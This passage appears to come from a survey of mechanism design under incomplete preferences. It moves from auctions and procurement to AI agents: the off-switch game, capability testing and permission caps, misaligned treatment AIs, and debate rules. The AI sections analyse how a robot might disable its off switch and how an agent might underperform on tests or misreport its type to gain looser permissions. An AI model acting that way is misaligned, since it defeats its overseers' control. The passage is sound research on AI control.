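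Telling others more about the analysts' signals can help here. Suppose the chief executive prefers investing to doing nothing and doing nothing to exiting, and has some evidence that both analysts are more likely to have seen high demand than low. The mechanism lets her propose that the firm exit after two "high" reports and invest after two "low" ones. She gains from this proposal if both analysts are reversing their signals but loses if they are truthful, so she makes it only in the first case, which eliminates the bad equilibrium. Yan proves that information about other players can help a designer eliminate bad equilibria but can never make truth-telling an equilibrium when it wasn't one before, because truth-telling then has to be best after every possible signal instead of only on average.

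In some mechanisms, reporting preferences truthfully is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever anyone else does. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at 8, bidding 9 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 9, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding 7 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 8, and then she loses an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. She can therefore bid 8 without knowing anything about the other bidders.

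Auctions can make truth-telling a dominant strategy because every bidder would rather pay less. If the players may rank three or more outcomes in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Any deterministic rule that can select every outcome and makes truth-telling a dominant strategy is then dictatorial, meaning that it always selects one particular player's favorite outcome.

A designer can avoid this limit by requiring only that telling the truth be each player's best choice given her beliefs about the others, but then the mechanism depends on those beliefs. Suppose each of two bidders thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the winner pays her own bid. In equilibrium each bids half her value, so the item goes to the bidder who values it more. But if a bidder with a value of 8 is confident that her rival's value is low, she might bid 3 and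 lose to a rival with a value of 7 who bids 3.5. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) studies which goals a designer can reach whatever the players believe about each other. It shows that truth-telling must be a dominant strategy if the goal specifies one outcome for every combination of types and each player's preferences depend only on her own type. A designer who requires this kind of robustness therefore faces the Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit again wherever that theorem applies.

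### Bidders who cannot rank the item against its price

The advice to bid your true value in a second-price auction assumes that you have a single true value. Suppose Ida knows only that an item is worth between 6 and 10 to her. She follows the unanimity rule, so she prefers one bid to another only if it is at least as good for every value in that range, whatever the others bid, and better in at least one case. Her rival Jon values the item at 7 and bids 7.

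| Ida's bid | Result | Ida's gain if the item is worth 6 | Ida's gain if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Jon wins and pays 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Ida wins and pays 7 | −1 | 3 |

Neither bid is better at both values, so Ida does not rank them. The same goes for any two bids from 6 to 10, since a rival bid between them would leave her unsure whether she wanted to win. Bids outside that range are dominated. Bidding 5 is worse than bidding 6 because it changes the result only when she could have won at a price below 6. Bidding 11 is worse than bidding 10 because it changes the result only when she wins at a price above 10. So Ida may reasonably bid 6 and let Jon have the item, even though it might be worth 10 to her.

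Uncertainty about the value alone would not have this effect. If Ida thought every value from 6 to 10 equally likely and cared about her average gain, she would bid 8. If she judged each result by the worst case, she would bid 6. Both rules rank every pair of bids, so the second-price auction would again give her a dominant strategy.

Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, study auctions for bidders like Ida, whom they call Knightian after the economist Frank Knight. Such a bidder might consult several experts, trust that at least one is right, and end up with several probability distributions for the item's value. If she cares only about average gains, only the average of each distribution matters, so the model can replace the distributions with a set of possible values.

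Ida has no single value to report, so the natural truthful report is the whole range. *Knightian Auctions* (2011) extends the idea of a dominant strategy to bidders like her. A report is dominant if it is at least as good as any other report, whatever the other bidders do and whichever possible value is the true one. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this standard is too demanding to be useful, even if bidders can report ranges.

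The main step is short for a single item. With the others' reports fixed, let q be Ida's probability of winning and p her average payment if she reports the range from 1 to 3, and let q′ and p′ be the same quantities if she reports 2 to 4.

1. If her range really is 1 to 3, reporting it must be at least as good as the other report at every value in the range, including 2 and 3. So 2q − p ≥ 2q′ − p′ and 3q − p ≥ 3q′ − p′.
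2. If her range really is 2 to 4, both inequalities must hold in reverse.
3. Both are therefore equalities. Subtracting one from the other gives q = q′, and then p = p′.

When bidders report ranges of possible values for an item, a mechanism with dominant strategies must treat overlapping ranges identically. The range from 2 to 4 overlaps the one from 3 to 5, and if all such ranges are possible, a chain of overlaps connects even very distant ones. If ten bidders all report 0 to 2, at least one of them wins with a probability of at most one tenth. If she reports 1,000 to 1,002 instead, her probability does not change, although the item is now worth about a thousand times as much to her. The expected value of the item to its recipient is then at most 102, when it could have been at least 1,000. Dominant strategies can still work well when the possible ranges are far enough apart not to overlap.

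### What undominated bids guarantee

Designers can do much better if they require only that bidders avoid dominated strategies. For auctions of several identical items, Chiesa and colleagues use the Vickrey mechanism, which extends the second-price auction. They assume that each additional copy is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. A bidder's undominated strategies are then exactly those in which her bid for each copy lies within her range of values for that copy.

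Suppose a bidder's ranges for three copies are 100 to 110, 95 to 105 and 90 to 100, and she bids 113, 98 and 80. If she moves only the two bids outside their ranges to the nearest end, she bids 110, 98 and 90, which dominates her original bids. Bidding the top of every range is not always at least as good as her original bids, and neither is bidding the bottom of every range.

If there are m copies and no range is wider than δ, the total value of the copies to the people who receive them is at most 2mδ below the maximum. The factor of 2 appears because the winner may overestimate a copy's value to her while the loser underestimates its value to him. For example, suppose one bidder thinks each copy is worth 90 or 100 to her, the other thinks it is worth 100 or 110 to him, and both bid 100. If the first bidder wins the tie but her true value is 90 and the other's is 110, the loss is 20 per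 copy, or twice the width of either range. For ten copies and ranges $100 wide, the loss is at most $2,000, which is negligible if each copy is worth about a million dollars.

No mechanism with finitely many strategies can guarantee a maximum loss much below 2mδ(1 − 1/n), where n is the number of bidders. This bound is close to the Vickrey guarantee when there are many bidders, but only half of it when there are two. The bound applies to mechanisms that let bidders report their full ranges, so asking them for more information does not remove the loss.

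These bounds assume that each item has a true value to each bidder, which the bidder does not know. If Ida instead has no exchange rate between the item and money, there is no true value to measure the loss against. The bounds still apply in a weaker sense, since they limit the loss for every assignment of values within the bidders' ranges. But giving the item to Jon may be a mistake under some assignments and not under others.

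The guarantee also depends on the type of auction. *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) shows that when a single number describes each player's valuation, any mechanism in which truth-telling is dominant for ordinary players still works well for Knightian players who avoid dominated strategies. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the same pricing to auctions in which players can bid on any combination of different goods. *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) proves that in these auctions, the mechanism guarantees only very poor results when Knightian players avoid dominated strategies.

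Results improve if bidders minimize their maximum regret, which is the most they could turn out to have lost by not bidding differently. In the single-item auction, Ida would then bid 8. Her regret would be at most about 2, either because the item is worth 10 and she loses to a bid just above 8, or because it is worth 6 and she wins at a price just below 8. If she bid 6, her regret could be almost 4. *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) proves that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism performs very well if bidders minimize regret, even if they do so only to choose among undominated bids.

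Menon and Larson (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information*, find a similar contrast in a setting without payments. Residents of a street want a school close to their ideal location, but each knows only an interval that contains it. If a mechanism must make the truthful report best for each resident wherever in the interval the ideal location lies, it can do no better than one that ignores the reports and always builds in the same place. The argument from overlapping ranges works here too, because the only point on a line equally far from two different places is their midpoint. If residents minimize regret instead, and no interval is wider than δ, a mechanism can keep the worst-case excess in the average distance within 3δ/4 of the lowest achievable.

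According to Chiesa and colleagues, Giuseppe Lopomo, Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon were the first to study mechanisms for players who use the unanimity rule. These three asked when a designer can capture the gains that players make from their private information, and also applied the approach to contracts between a principal and an agent.

### Gaps on the buyer's side

The person running an auction may also have incomplete preferences. *Generalized Agent-mediated Procurement Auctions* (Bonatti, Faella and colleagues, 2016) considers a buyer who wants a service but has only a partial ranking of the possible contracts. Each firm submits a list of contracts it would accept, and the mechanism deletes a contract if another firm offers one that the buyer strictly prefers. If more than one firm still has a contract on its list, a fixed order of priority decides which firm wins. The winner then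 chooses which of its remaining contracts to leave to the buyer.

Bonatti and colleagues show that a firm can gain by overbidding, which means offering a contract it would lose money on. In an example adapted from theirs, a traveler prefers a luxury trip to both a fast one and a cheap one, but does not rank the fast trip against the cheap one. Aero can profit only from the fast trip and Blue only from the cheap one. If both firms are truthful, both offers remain, and Aero wins because it has priority. But if Blue also offers the luxury trip, Aero's offer is deleted. Blue then wins, withdraws the luxury trip and sells the traveler the cheap one.

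The trick would fail if the traveler strictly preferred the fast trip to the cheap one. Aero's offer would then eliminate Blue's cheap trip, leaving Blue with only the luxury trip, which it would sell at a loss. The trick would also work if the traveler were indifferent between the fast and cheap trips, but exact ties are much less common than unranked pairs. The harm to the buyer is also limited, because overbidding never leads to a contract that she ranks strictly below the one she would otherwise have got. If the buyer can make a contract with every firm that has an offer left, not just one, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, so firms gain nothing by overbidding.

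They also prove an impossibility result that doesn't depend on gaps in the buyer's ranking. No mechanism that picks a single winner and contract from the firms' lists alone can always choose a contract from the winner's list while also avoiding contracts that the buyer ranks strictly below another firm's offer and giving firms no reason to misreport. The proof needs only two contracts, which the buyer does rank. A firm willing to accept both submits the same list regardless of which it prefers. Whichever contract the mechanism then picks, a firm that prefers the other would do better by listing only that one.

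### Asking for only part of a ranking

A player may also have a full ranking that the mechanism never receives. Menon and Larson draw this distinction when comparing their work with two papers by Nathanaël Hyafil and Craig Boutilier. Players don't know their exact preferences in Menon and Larson's model or in that of Chiesa and colleagues. As Menon and Larson understand it, players in Hyafil and Boutilier's model know their preferences fully, and only the mechanism's information is partial. In that setting, mechanisms that minimize regret can be approximately efficient while leaving players little to gain from lying.

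Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, describe both situations. Bob wants piano lessons and cannot say whether he prefers Mary's class of three or Carl's individual lessons until he has tried both. Alice has asked a software agent to search for a phone. She could compare any two phones, but giving the agent her complete ranking would take as much work as looking through the offers herself, so the agent works with a partial ranking and returns a short list. In both cases the program should leave some pairs unranked and refer them to the user, but only Alice can compare them immediately.

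The paper also proposes a rule for gaps in preferences involving lotteries. If someone strictly prefers one lottery to another with the same probabilities, she must strictly prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. So if Bob does not rank the two kinds of lesson, he has no reason to prefer a lottery that favors Mary to one that favors Carl. The rule conflicts with judging lotteries by their averages. Judged that way, the earlier coin toss between (3, 6) and (6, 3) is better than a guaranteed (4, 4), although neither of its results is better than (4, 4). A designer who uses lotteries therefore has to know which of these principles the players follow.

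A mechanism that asks for too little information can undermine truth-telling even when players can rank every outcome. Bonatti and colleagues point out that a second-price auction stops being truthful if a bidder cannot enter her exact value. Suppose bids must be multiples of 4, Ida values the item at exactly 9, and her rival bids 8 and wins ties. If Ida bids 8, the closest allowed bid to her value, she loses. If she bids 12, she wins, pays 8 and gains 1. Allowing bids of 9 would solve this problem. But a finer scale does not help if Ida cannot rank the item against amounts between 6 and 10, because she cannot say whether she would rather have the item or the 8 she would pay for it.

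## Theory of mechanisms for AI agents whose preferences are unknown

A person who delegates to an AI agent may not know what training has led the agent to want, and the agent may not know what the person wants. The off-switch game, an influential early model, dealt with an agent that doesn't know the person's preferences, while recent work on mechanisms deals with a designer who doesn't know the agent's preferences.

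### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Only the person knows U, which is her type. Both players know the rules, the probability distribution of U, and that the robot wants whatever is best for the person.

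Suppose a robot thinks a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 8, because a person who chooses well stops the plan exactly when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or dropping the plan, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might help and might harm. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting.

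The robot's uncertainty matters more if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e to the uncertain robot, so it waits as long as e is below one third. Waiting is worth 10(1 − e) to the certain robot, so any chance of error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Disabling the switch is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that doubts everything is of little use. Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

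Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a game of the kind Harsanyi described by replacing the person who makes mistakes with a rational player who sometimes has exactly the opposite utility function. The robot is then unsure both of the plan's value and of which utility function the person has. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it odd to model a fallible person as someone who minimizes her own utility. In their version, the person repeatedly tells the robot which of two options she prefers, such as two amounts of butter in a risotto, and the robot estimates her utility function from her answers. Her utility function is private, but the distribution it comes from and the typical size of her errors are common knowledge. They again find that the robot leaves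 its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, and that she has no reason to lie.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe people who leave options unranked, either because they have several utility functions or because they cannot tell apart options of nearly equal value. A person with several utility functions can undermine the case for deference without making any mistake, though this is an inference from the original game, not a result in these papers. Suppose she cares about speed and safety, has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and scores switching the robot off as (0, 0). The robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth (3, −2) or (−2, 3). She ranks neither against (0, 0), so she may reasonably switch the robot off in both cases. Waiting then yields (0, 0), while acting yields an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both criteria. A robot that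 shares her preferences and judges actions by their averages will therefore strictly prefer to act without asking.

This cannot happen if she always decides as if she had one fixed weight on speed. She then stops only plans whose weighted value is zero or less, so the plans she stops cannot, on average, be better than doing nothing on both criteria. The theorem about deference therefore requires the person to have complete preferences, or at least to behave consistently enough to seem as if she does.

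### Capabilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In the off-switch game, the robot is assumed to want what the person wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop that assumption and take the designer's point of view. An agent's type has four parts: the actions it can carry out, its payoff function, its belief about the state of the world, and the quality of the private signal it will receive about that state. The designer commits to rules in advance.

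1. The agent, which knows its type, makes a report.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which specifies an action for every signal the agent might receive.
3. The agent receives its signal and chooses an action.
4. The agent gets its own payoff from the action, plus a reward that may depend on the report, the action and the state.

A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition. The report can be a statement, a test score, a track record, or anything else the designer can observe before deciding what to allow.

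Agents can hide capabilities they have but cannot demonstrate ones they lack, so a good translator can pass for a bad one but not the reverse. Bergemann and colleagues represent this with a relation that holds from one type to another when the first can pass every test the second can. The relation is a preorder, and it may be incomplete, since an agent that can only write code and an agent that can only trade stocks cannot pass for each other.

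The classical revelation principle assumes that any type can claim to be any other. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, point out that the principle can fail when an agent's true type limits what it can claim. Suppose every agent wants access to a tool, but the designer wants only weak and medium agents to have it. Strong agents can pass as medium and medium agents can pass as weak, but strong agents cannot pass as weak. If agents who report "medium" get access, strong agents will report "medium" too. The designer can instead give access only to agents who report "weak". Weak and medium agents will then get the tool and strong agents will not, but this rule depends on medium agents lying about their type.

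The preorder rules out this example. By transitivity, a strong agent that can pass as medium can also pass as weak, so the designer cannot reach the goal at all. Under this assumption, Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for AI agents. Any outcome that some mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which the agent reports its type honestly and then follows the recommended plan.

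### Honesty and obedience together

Because the agent acts after reporting, the designer has to deter combinations of lying and disobedience. For example, an agent might claim to be less capable than it is and then ignore the plan meant for less capable agents.

Obedience alone limits what a designer can achieve. Suppose the designer wants an agent to wait in routine cases and act in urgent ones, and only the agent can tell which is which. The agent prefers acting to waiting by 3 in routine cases and by 4 in urgent ones. A bonus of between 3 and 4 for waiting then makes it do what the designer wants. If the agent instead preferred acting by 4 in routine cases and by 3 in urgent ones, no bonus would work, because it would need to be both at least 4 and at most 3.

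The general condition for obedience is that the agent cannot raise its total payoff, leaving out rewards, over any cycle of signals by taking the action meant for the next signal each time. If it can do so for some cycle, no reward that depends only on the action can make it obey. The condition for honesty applies the same test to cycles of types in which each type can claim to be the next. The value of a false claim includes whatever the agent could gain by disobeying afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer whose rewards do not depend on the state can implement a policy exactly when the policy passes the test for obedience and some rewards that secure obedience also pass the test for honesty.

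Hidden preferences are therefore harder to deal with than hidden capabilities, at least when an agent's capabilities alone determine what it can claim. If one type can pass as another but not the reverse, that lie is not part of any cycle, and the designer can deter it by paying the more capable type more. Two types with the same capabilities but different preferences can each pass as the other, which creates a cycle, so the test for honesty can fail.

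Designers who can only give or refuse permissions face tighter limits. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sees a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human wants an action equal to θ, the agent wants θ plus some bias b, and the designer can cap the action. If the designer knew the bias, the best cap would be 1 − b, or the agent's highest possible action if that is lower. Suppose one agent can take actions up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while another can take actions up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The best caps are 0.8 and 0.6, so the more capable agent would do better by performing poorly in the test and getting the looser cap. Testing is no better than setting one cap for everyone if bias rises with capability, but if bias falls, the designer does as well as if she knew each agent's type.

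When all agents are equally capable and differ only in bias, asking them about their bias is useless, because more biased agents want looser caps and the human wants to give them tighter ones. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permissions beats a single cap at 1 − √(m² + v) in this case, where m is the average bias and v its variance, provided no agent's bias exceeds that cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, a human who knew it would set the cap at 0.9 or 0.5 respectively, but the best single cap is about 0.64.

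*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model to agents whose types change over time. The designer can then reward present behavior with future permissions. A version of the revelation principle still holds, and the designer still has to deter lying and disobedience together.

### Several agents and what they believe about each other

When several agents interact, each has to anticipate what the others will do, so an agent's type must also include its beliefs about the others, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on, as in Mertens and Zamir's construction. Bergemann and colleagues do not assume a common prior. They offer the model as a benchmark and acknowledge that present AI systems may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

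The designer can base rewards on these beliefs. Suppose each of two agents has type H or L. Half the time, the state is high and both agents are H. The rest of the time, the state is low and one agent is L and the other is H, with each equally likely to be the L agent. An H agent therefore thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain the other is H. Both agents always want to take the high action, but the human wants them to take it only when the state is high.

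The mechanism bans every pair of actions except the one the human would want if the reports were true. It also subtracts from each agent's payoff whatever that agent gains from the required action, so the remaining payoff is only a score for how well the beliefs implied by the agent's report predict the other agent's report.

| | The other reports H | The other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
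| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent averages 5/9 by reporting H and 1/3 by reporting L, while an L agent gets 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. Both types therefore score higher by being honest, and the agents always take the actions the human wants. In general, if no two types of the same agent have the same beliefs about the others' types, large enough scores can make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any rule the agents can physically follow. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents can be large because they need not cost any money.

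The designer has to know what each type believes. If an H agent actually thought the other was H with probability 0.9, it would average 0.71 by reporting H and 0.8 by reporting L, so it would lie. If two types had different preferences but the same beliefs about the others, no score based on the others' reports could tell them apart. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium in this example. In another, one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, whatever their types. Neither gains by switching, both always take the low action, and the human gets the right result only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave excluding such equilibria to future work.

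Another of their mechanisms uses common knowledge about preferences instead. Two agents see θ and each choose an action, which the human wants to equal θ. Suppose it is common knowledge that the agents' biases are exactly opposite, but the human does not know how large they are. A penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between the actions then reduces each agent's error to a tenth of its bias, and a larger penalty reduces it further. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2, the agents choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. But if both biases were 0.2, both agents would choose θ + 0.2, and the penalty would have no effect. The method also covers other relationships between the biases that the designer knows, as long as each bias determines the other and one always falls when the other rises.

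### What would change if the agent had gaps in its preferences

Bergemann and colleagues give each agent a real-number payoff for every combination of actions and states, so every agent in their model can rank all its outcomes. An agent's ranking may be secret, but the model excludes agents that have no such ranking. The paper does not discuss those agents, so what follows is an analysis of its proofs.

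The revelation principle still holds, because any deviation from honesty and obedience was already available to the agent in the original mechanism. If the agent's original choices were undominated, honesty and obedience are undominated too. However, lying may also be undominated, so the agent may still lie, and a tiny bonus for honesty would not rule this out.

The tests for honesty and obedience no longer work in their present form. Suppose the agent that must wait in routine cases has two criteria and no exchange rate between them. Acting beats waiting by 5 on one criterion and 1 on the other in routine cases, and by 6 and 2 in urgent ones. With equal weights, these are the average gains of 3 and 4 in the original example. If a bonus for waiting counts in full on both criteria, it must be at least 5 for the agent to prefer waiting in routine cases but at most 2 for it to prefer acting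 in urgent ones, so no bonus achieves both. For any fixed weighting of the criteria, secret or not, some bonus would work.

If the designer requires only that obedience be undominated, any bonus between 1 and 6 is enough, but in at least one kind of case disobedience is also undominated. The original condition therefore splits into two, and the designer has to choose between a standard that is very hard to meet and one that does not ensure obedience. The original tests add up comparisons around a cycle. When preferences are incomplete, each comparison may hold under a different weight, so adding them up no longer proves anything.

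Whether scoring agents on each other's reports works depends on how they value the reward. If the reward counts toward every criterion, a large enough one outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying. If the reward is a separate criterion that the agent cannot trade off against the others, no reward is large enough to make it prefer honesty when a lie would help on another criterion. Permissions are more reliable in this respect because an agent cannot take an action they block, whether or not it could have ranked that action. The designer still may not know which of the remaining actions the agent will choose.

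### Limits that do not depend on the agent's incentives

A designer who cannot influence an AI system through rewards can still limit the harm it does. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who gains 1 for each patient a treatment helps and loses 1 for each patient it harms. The designer knows what share of each group of patients the treatment helps, but not how further data about a patient predict success. The AI knows how these data predict success, and may want either what the designer wants or the opposite. The designer does not assign a probability to the AI being aligned, and instead weighs the best case against the worst.

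As safeguards, the designer can fix the share of each group that the AI may treat and limit how informative its data are. Suppose the treatment helps 60 patients out of 100 and harms the other 40. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 60 − 40 = 20. If an AI with perfect data must treat 60 patients, an aligned one treats those who would be helped, for a net benefit of 60. A misaligned one treats the 40 who would be harmed and 20 others, for a net benefit of 20 − 40 = −20. Compared with treating everyone, using the AI gains 40 if it is aligned and loses 40 if it is misaligned.

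Now suppose that, given the data, no patient's chance of success is ever above 80 percent, and the AI must treat 75 patients. The best case is 60 successes and 15 failures, a net of 45. The worst is 40 successes and 35 failures, a net of 5. The designer now risks 15 to gain 25. With tighter limits of this kind, the ratio of gain to risk can approach 5 to 1 in this group, but it stays below 1.25 to 1 in a group where the treatment helps 90 percent. This fits Fudenberg and Liang's general result that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups where the treatment helps about half the patients.

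They assume that the designer has a fixed exchange rate between the best case and the worst. A designer without one would, like Row, have two criteria, and the trade-off curve that Fudenberg and Liang calculate would be her set of undominated results. She would still need to know the success rate in each group. If the treatment helped 40 percent of patients instead of 60, the supposedly safe policy of treating everyone would lose 20.

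### Debates between agents that want to win

Heckett and Conitzer assume that everyone knows what the agents want. Two debaters argue for opposite courses of action, and each wants only to win. The judge does not know which arguments are available to them. In their running example, a politician asks two economists for four historical cases each. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, so both can supply four. The politician wants to choose the economist with more cases, but cannot check all of history.

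If the economists do not know each other's cases, the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist then does best by submitting their highest-ranked set, whatever the other does. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, while the wrong economist, with 8 cases, can form only 70 and so wins about 0.2 percent of the time. If the politician asked each for only one case, the wrong economist would win 20 percent of the time.

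If each side's options are common knowledge between the debaters, the judge can do better with a different rule. She highlights some arguments at random, prefers highlighted ones to the rest, and decides at random in advance which highlighted argument beats which. The side with more options will probably have an argument that beats all of the few highlighted ones available to its opponent. As that side's advantage in options grows, the lowest achievable error falls faster than any inverse power of the advantage. When options are private, in some cases no rule can make the error fall faster than in inverse proportion to the advantage.

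This common knowledge covers options, but both rules also depend on the debaters' preferences being known and complete. A debater that has no ranking between winning with a misleading argument and losing with an honest one might hold back its highest-ranked argument. The judge would then wrongly infer that the debater lacked evidence. Designing a good rule is also hard in itself, because deciding whether a rule exists that always picks the right side is NP-complete, even when the judge knows the probability of every scenario.

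### Agents that read each other's programs or act for a user

AI agents that can inspect each other's programs may be able to cooperate without a designer. Suppose Ada and Ben can split a prize of 10 or fight over it at a cost of 2 each. Ada is strong with probability 0.3 and would then win with probability 0.8. Otherwise she is weak and would win with probability 0.4. Fighting is worth 6 to a strong Ada and 2 to a weak one. If Ben offers 6, both types accept and he keeps 4. If he offers 2, only a weak Ada accepts. He then keeps 8 with probability 0.7 and expects 0 from fighting a strong Ada, so he averages 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. He therefore offers 2, and they fight whenever she is strong.

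A strong Ada could prove her strength by showing Ben her plans, but suppose this would cut her chance of winning to one half. Fighting would then be worth only 3 to her, so Ben could offer her just 3. She therefore keeps her plans secret. However, her program can reveal them only if Ben's program has already committed to giving her 6.5 when it sees proof of strength. She then gets 6.5 instead of 6, and Ben gets 3.5 instead of 0. For this to work, Ada must be able to verify Ben's program and rely on it, and Ben must not be able to learn her plans just by reading her program. Both players must also rank the agreement above a fight. If Ada has no ranking of the two, she may fight anyway.

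A user has to decide how honestly to describe her preferences to an agent that acts for her. Suppose she values an item in a second-price auction at 8, and her agent always bids three quarters of the value she reports. If she reports 8, it bids 6. She would do better with a bid of 8, so she should exaggerate. In general, the most she can gain by misdescribing her preferences is her highest payoff from any description minus her payoff from an honest one.

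A safeguard that changes what the agent does after an honest description therefore encourages dishonesty if some other description still leads to the better result. A firm limit of 6 on all bids would not have this effect, because no description could get around it. The argument assumes that the user knows how the agent responds to descriptions and can rank the results. If she cannot rank them, there may be no single best result to compare with the result of an honest description, and the gain from misdescription cannot be expressed as a number.

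### Whether AI systems have preferences at all

Bergemann and colleagues give three justifications for attributing preferences to AI systems. Literally, a system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. Metaphorically, they are a compact description of coherent choices, regardless of the process that produces them. Coherent preferences are also a standard that systems will tend to meet, because competition will penalize agents whose inconsistent choices others can exploit.

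The literal view needs care because a reward in training changes how a system later behaves regardless of the system's preferences, while a reward in a mechanism works only if the agent takes it into account when choosing. Bergemann and colleagues reply that selection can produce the same behavior without understanding, because policies that earn more reward survive. On this view, peer scoring depends on how often other agents actually make each report, and the hierarchy of beliefs may not matter.

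The argument from competition supports consistency more than completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by planning ahead as if it had an exchange rate, as Row can when deciding whether to stop or continue.

The remaining view, that preferences are a description of choices, is the easiest to defend, but it also has a problem. Bergemann and colleagues accept that a system's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. But if the designer explains the rules and rewards to the system, that explanation becomes part of the prompt, and the system may then act on different preferences from the ones the designer measured and built the mechanism around.

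Fudenberg and Liang's approach is less exposed to this problem. They say an AI is misaligned if its effective objective differs from the designer's, even if it is not malicious, conscious or deceptive. Their worst case covers every way of choosing the permitted number of patients, so the designer's limits hold even if the system has no stable preferences.

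## Experiments testing the two assumptions in people and language models

Experiments are needed to find out whether people or language models can rank every pair of options, and whether they act as if they know each other's rankings. The simplest experiment would offer someone two options and record which one they take, but their choice can't show whether they had a ranking of the two.

### Why a forced choice cannot reveal a gap

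Suppose an experimenter makes Row choose between (3, 0) and (1, 2), and Row takes (3, 0). Row may prefer it, consider the two equally good, or have no ranking and have taken one because the experiment required it. The choice doesn't show which explanation is right because, as Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, someone with complete preferences could have picked whatever an undecided person picks from two options.

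A series of choices can reveal more than a single choice. If Row takes (3, 0) over (1, 2), and later takes (1, 2) over (3.1, 0), no fixed and complete ranking explains both choices, because (3.1, 0) is better than (3, 0). But Row may have made a mistake, or changed its mind in between. Inferring a gap therefore requires assumptions about Row's rationality, like the conditions that van Hees and colleagues derive for small-improvement arguments. Researchers who can't control which options people choose from face a further problem. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, it is computationally hard to check whether a set of choices fits any preference.

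Experimenters have therefore given people alternatives to choosing, such as postponing the decision, leaving it to chance or saying that they don't know.

### Paying to postpone

Danan recruited people for two sessions and offered them a sure gain or a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit to one in the first session or wait until the second. People who cannot rank the options might wait, but so might people who consider them equally good, so some offers included a small bonus for committing in the first session. An indifferent person should take the bonus, so Danan interprets giving it up as a sign that the person could not rank the options.

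Using this design, Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006) found that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Their measure of indecisiveness was also stable across lotteries with different amounts of risk. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) used real goods and let one group pay a small cost to defer. Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022) reports that the goods in that experiment were headsets and that 35 percent of subjects deferred at least some of their choices. When people in this group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of a group that had to choose every time.

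But people can have other reasons to wait. Suppose a woman will find out next week whether she has a large bill to pay, and will want the sure gain if she does and the lottery if she doesn't. She might pay to postpone her choice even if she could rank the two options today. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that Danan and Ziegelmeyer have to assume a link between incomplete preferences and a desire for flexibility. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people's preferences may change between sessions, or that people may still be learning what they want. They note that Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence of such learning in their own data.

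### Letting chance decide

Cettolin and Riedl avoided postponement by offering to make the choice at random. They gave students at Maastricht University 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls each, where drawing a ball of the student's chosen color won €15. Urn B held red and black balls in an unknown ratio, which stayed the same throughout. Urn A's ratio was known and shifted five balls at a time, from all red to all black. Students could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

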